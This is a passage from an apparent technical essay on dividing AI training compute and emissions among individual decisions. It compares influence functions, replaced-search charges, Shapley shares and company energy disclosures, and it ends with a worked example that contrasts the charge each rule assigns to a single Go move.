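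*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. A small fraction of the training text accounted for much of the influence on an output, but no single passage had a large effect. In the larger models, the most influential passages were related to the output by theme more than by wording. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li et al., 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests on fine-tuned language models, partly because changes in the weights don't reliably predict changes in behavior. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) got much more accurate predictions by calculating gradients through the training run.

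Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because each experience changes the policy and the policy determines what data come next. Removing one early game from AlphaGo Zero's training could have changed every later game. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu et al., 2025) therefore limits its analysis to the most recent batch of experience. It scores each record by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of the agent's action or of its expected return. Filtering out harmful records made learning faster, which suggests that the scores are informative. But scores for the latest batch can't be used to divide up the compute of a whole training run.

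### Charging for the search that training replaced

Another rule charges a decision for its replaced search, measured against a reference system without the training. If q is the quality of the agent's decision, the charge is

the smallest search budget at which the reference system reaches q

This amount doesn't depend on N, so using or copying the network more doesn't change it. Wasted training doesn't increase it, and two agents with identical weights are assigned the same amount for the same decision, whoever trained them. It can also distinguish hard decisions from easy ones. In the earlier example with two moves, the amount assigned to choosing the better one would be 11 simulations.

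Counting the search that the network replaces at each decision doesn't divide up the training compute, C, because the total can be far larger than C. After 4 million moves, Anthony and colleagues' Hex network would have replaced 40 billion search simulations, ten times as many as were used to label its training positions.

Assigning training compute to a single decision requires care because a weak system can find a good move by luck. A program that picks at random among 30 legal moves, without any search, finds the only winning move about 3% of the time. The comparison should therefore use the reference system's average result over repeated attempts or over a set of similar positions.

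The choice of reference system can greatly change the result. Under AlphaGo Zero's selection rule, a search took nearly 100 times as many simulations to try a good move when its network gave that move a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01. The same decision would therefore be assigned very different amounts of compute depending on which network was the reference. The reasoning-token horizon depends on its reference model, o3-mini, in the same way. An untrained reference would avoid this arbitrary choice, but an untrained language model can't answer questions however many tokens it writes.

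Sometimes no practical amount of search can match what training provides, as with KataGo and the ring attack or Stockfish and Leela's fortress. An exhaustive search would eventually succeed in a finite game, but Go has more than 10^170 legal positions, so the amount of search required would mean very little as a measurement. The limit is even clearer for facts. If a model has learned a person's date of birth, a system that was never given the date can't work it out with more computation. In such cases, researchers can report only that the amount of search replaced by training exceeds the largest budget tested.

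### How energy accounts treat training

Companies that report the energy use or emissions of AI models face the same joint cost, and they handle it in different ways.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) for Mistral Large 2 as of January 2025, after 18 months of use, and a marginal 1.14 grams for a 400-token response. Mistral describes the larger figure as the footprint of training, but Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025) takes it to cover both training and the 18 months of use. It also reports that, according to Mistral, training accounted for 95% of the model's life-cycle emissions.

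If training accounts for 95% of the emissions, it produced about 19,400 tonnes, as much as 17 billion responses at the marginal rate. The remaining 1,000 tonnes or so would cover about 900 million responses. Dividing the training emissions equally among them gives roughly 22 grams each, 19 times the marginal figure. This assumes that all use consisted of 400-token responses. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) notes that neither Mistral nor Google has disclosed cumulative usage.

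In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. They included idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling, but left training to future work. Counting only the AI chips gives 0.10 watt-hours, so even the decision-time figure depends on which equipment is included.

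| Account | Figure | Treatment of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, 2025 | 1.14 g CO2e per 400-token response | In a separate total, not divided |
| Elsworth and colleagues, 2025 | 0.24 Wh per median prompt | Left out |
| Energy use of AI inference, 2026 | 0.31 Wh per median query | Left out |
| Ostrovsky, 2026 | About 0.6 Wh per 100-word prompt | A share included |
| Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use, 2026 | 0.1 kg CO2e per million tokens, for training alone | Equal share per token, on a separate line |

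*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates 0.31 watt-hours for large models under realistic conditions. Ostrovsky's (2026) overview from Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, includes part of the energy used to develop the model but doesn't explain how the estimate divides that energy. The difference between 0.3 and 0.6 watt-hours doesn't measure the share for training, because the estimates cover different models and prompts.

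Equal shares depend heavily on N. At the white paper's default of 0.1 kilograms per million tokens, a 400-token response is assigned 0.04 grams of training emissions, about 500 times less than the 22 grams calculated for Mistral. The assumed training emissions differ only by a factor of two. Nearly all the rest of the gap comes from the number of tokens, which is 100 trillion in the white paper and about 360 billion in the calculation for Mistral.

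The definition of training is just as unsettled. The white paper bases its 10,000-tonne estimate on Meta's published figure for Llama 3.3, and warns that such estimates omit failed runs and experiments. According to Ostrovsky, final training runs make up less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Counting all of that compute as training would therefore more than quadruple the total.

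Distilled models need a separate rule. The white paper borrows one from recycling, where a product made from recycled aluminum is assigned the energy used to reprocess the metal but not the emissions of the original smelter. A student model's total would include the compute its teacher used to write the training examples, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Under this rule, the search-free chess network's total would include the 24 years of engine time used to produce its labels, but none of the work that went into building Stockfish. The white paper describes it as an advantage that the rule encourages distillation, which can reduce emissions. Casper and colleagues' count for regulators, by contrast, includes the teacher's training.

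Because these questions are open, the white paper recommends reporting training separately from inference for now. In its example of a small financial company, training makes up 32% to 56% of the emissions from the company's AI use. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes a standard that also separates the two, with a provider score that covers training and a consumer score for inference. Unlike Google's study, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) measures training and leaves inference to a later report.

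### One move under each rule

As an example of the rules, suppose a program like AlphaGo Zero is trained with 1.6 trillion forward passes, about as many as the earlier estimate for the three-day run, and uses 1,600 passes to choose each move. It plays 100 million moves in its lifetime. A tenth of the training would have been enough for 99 million of them, but the other million are hard moves that need all of it.

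Under the Shapley rule, all 100 million moves share the first 160 billion forward passes, or 1,600 each. The million hard moves share the remaining 1.44 trillion, which adds 1.44 million to each. The calculation for replaced search assumes Jones's rate, at which a network with a tenth of the training needs 15 times as much search to play equally well. The table gives the total charge in forward passes, including the 1,600 for the move's own search.

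| Rule | Easy move | Hard move | Hard move if the program plays ten times as many moves of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Equal shares | 17,600 | 17,600 | 3,200 |
| Shapley shares | 3,200 | 1.44 million | 146,000 |
| Whole cost | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Replaced search, reference with a tenth of the training | 1,600 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
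| Replaced search, reference with a hundredth of the training | 24,000 | 360,000 | 360,000 |

Figures for influence are missing because no existing method can reliably trace a move through millions of self-play games. The figures for replaced search are rough because Jones's average rate may not hold for a single move.

Depending on the method, the compute assigned to the same hard move ranges from 1,600 passes to 1.6 trillion. Only Shapley shares and replaced search assign different amounts to hard and easy moves. A move's Shapley share falls to about a tenth of its size when the program plays more, and any rule whose shares add up to the training total must behave similarly, because the same total is divided among more moves. The amount assigned by replaced search doesn't depend on how often the program plays, but changing the reference network multiplies it by 15.
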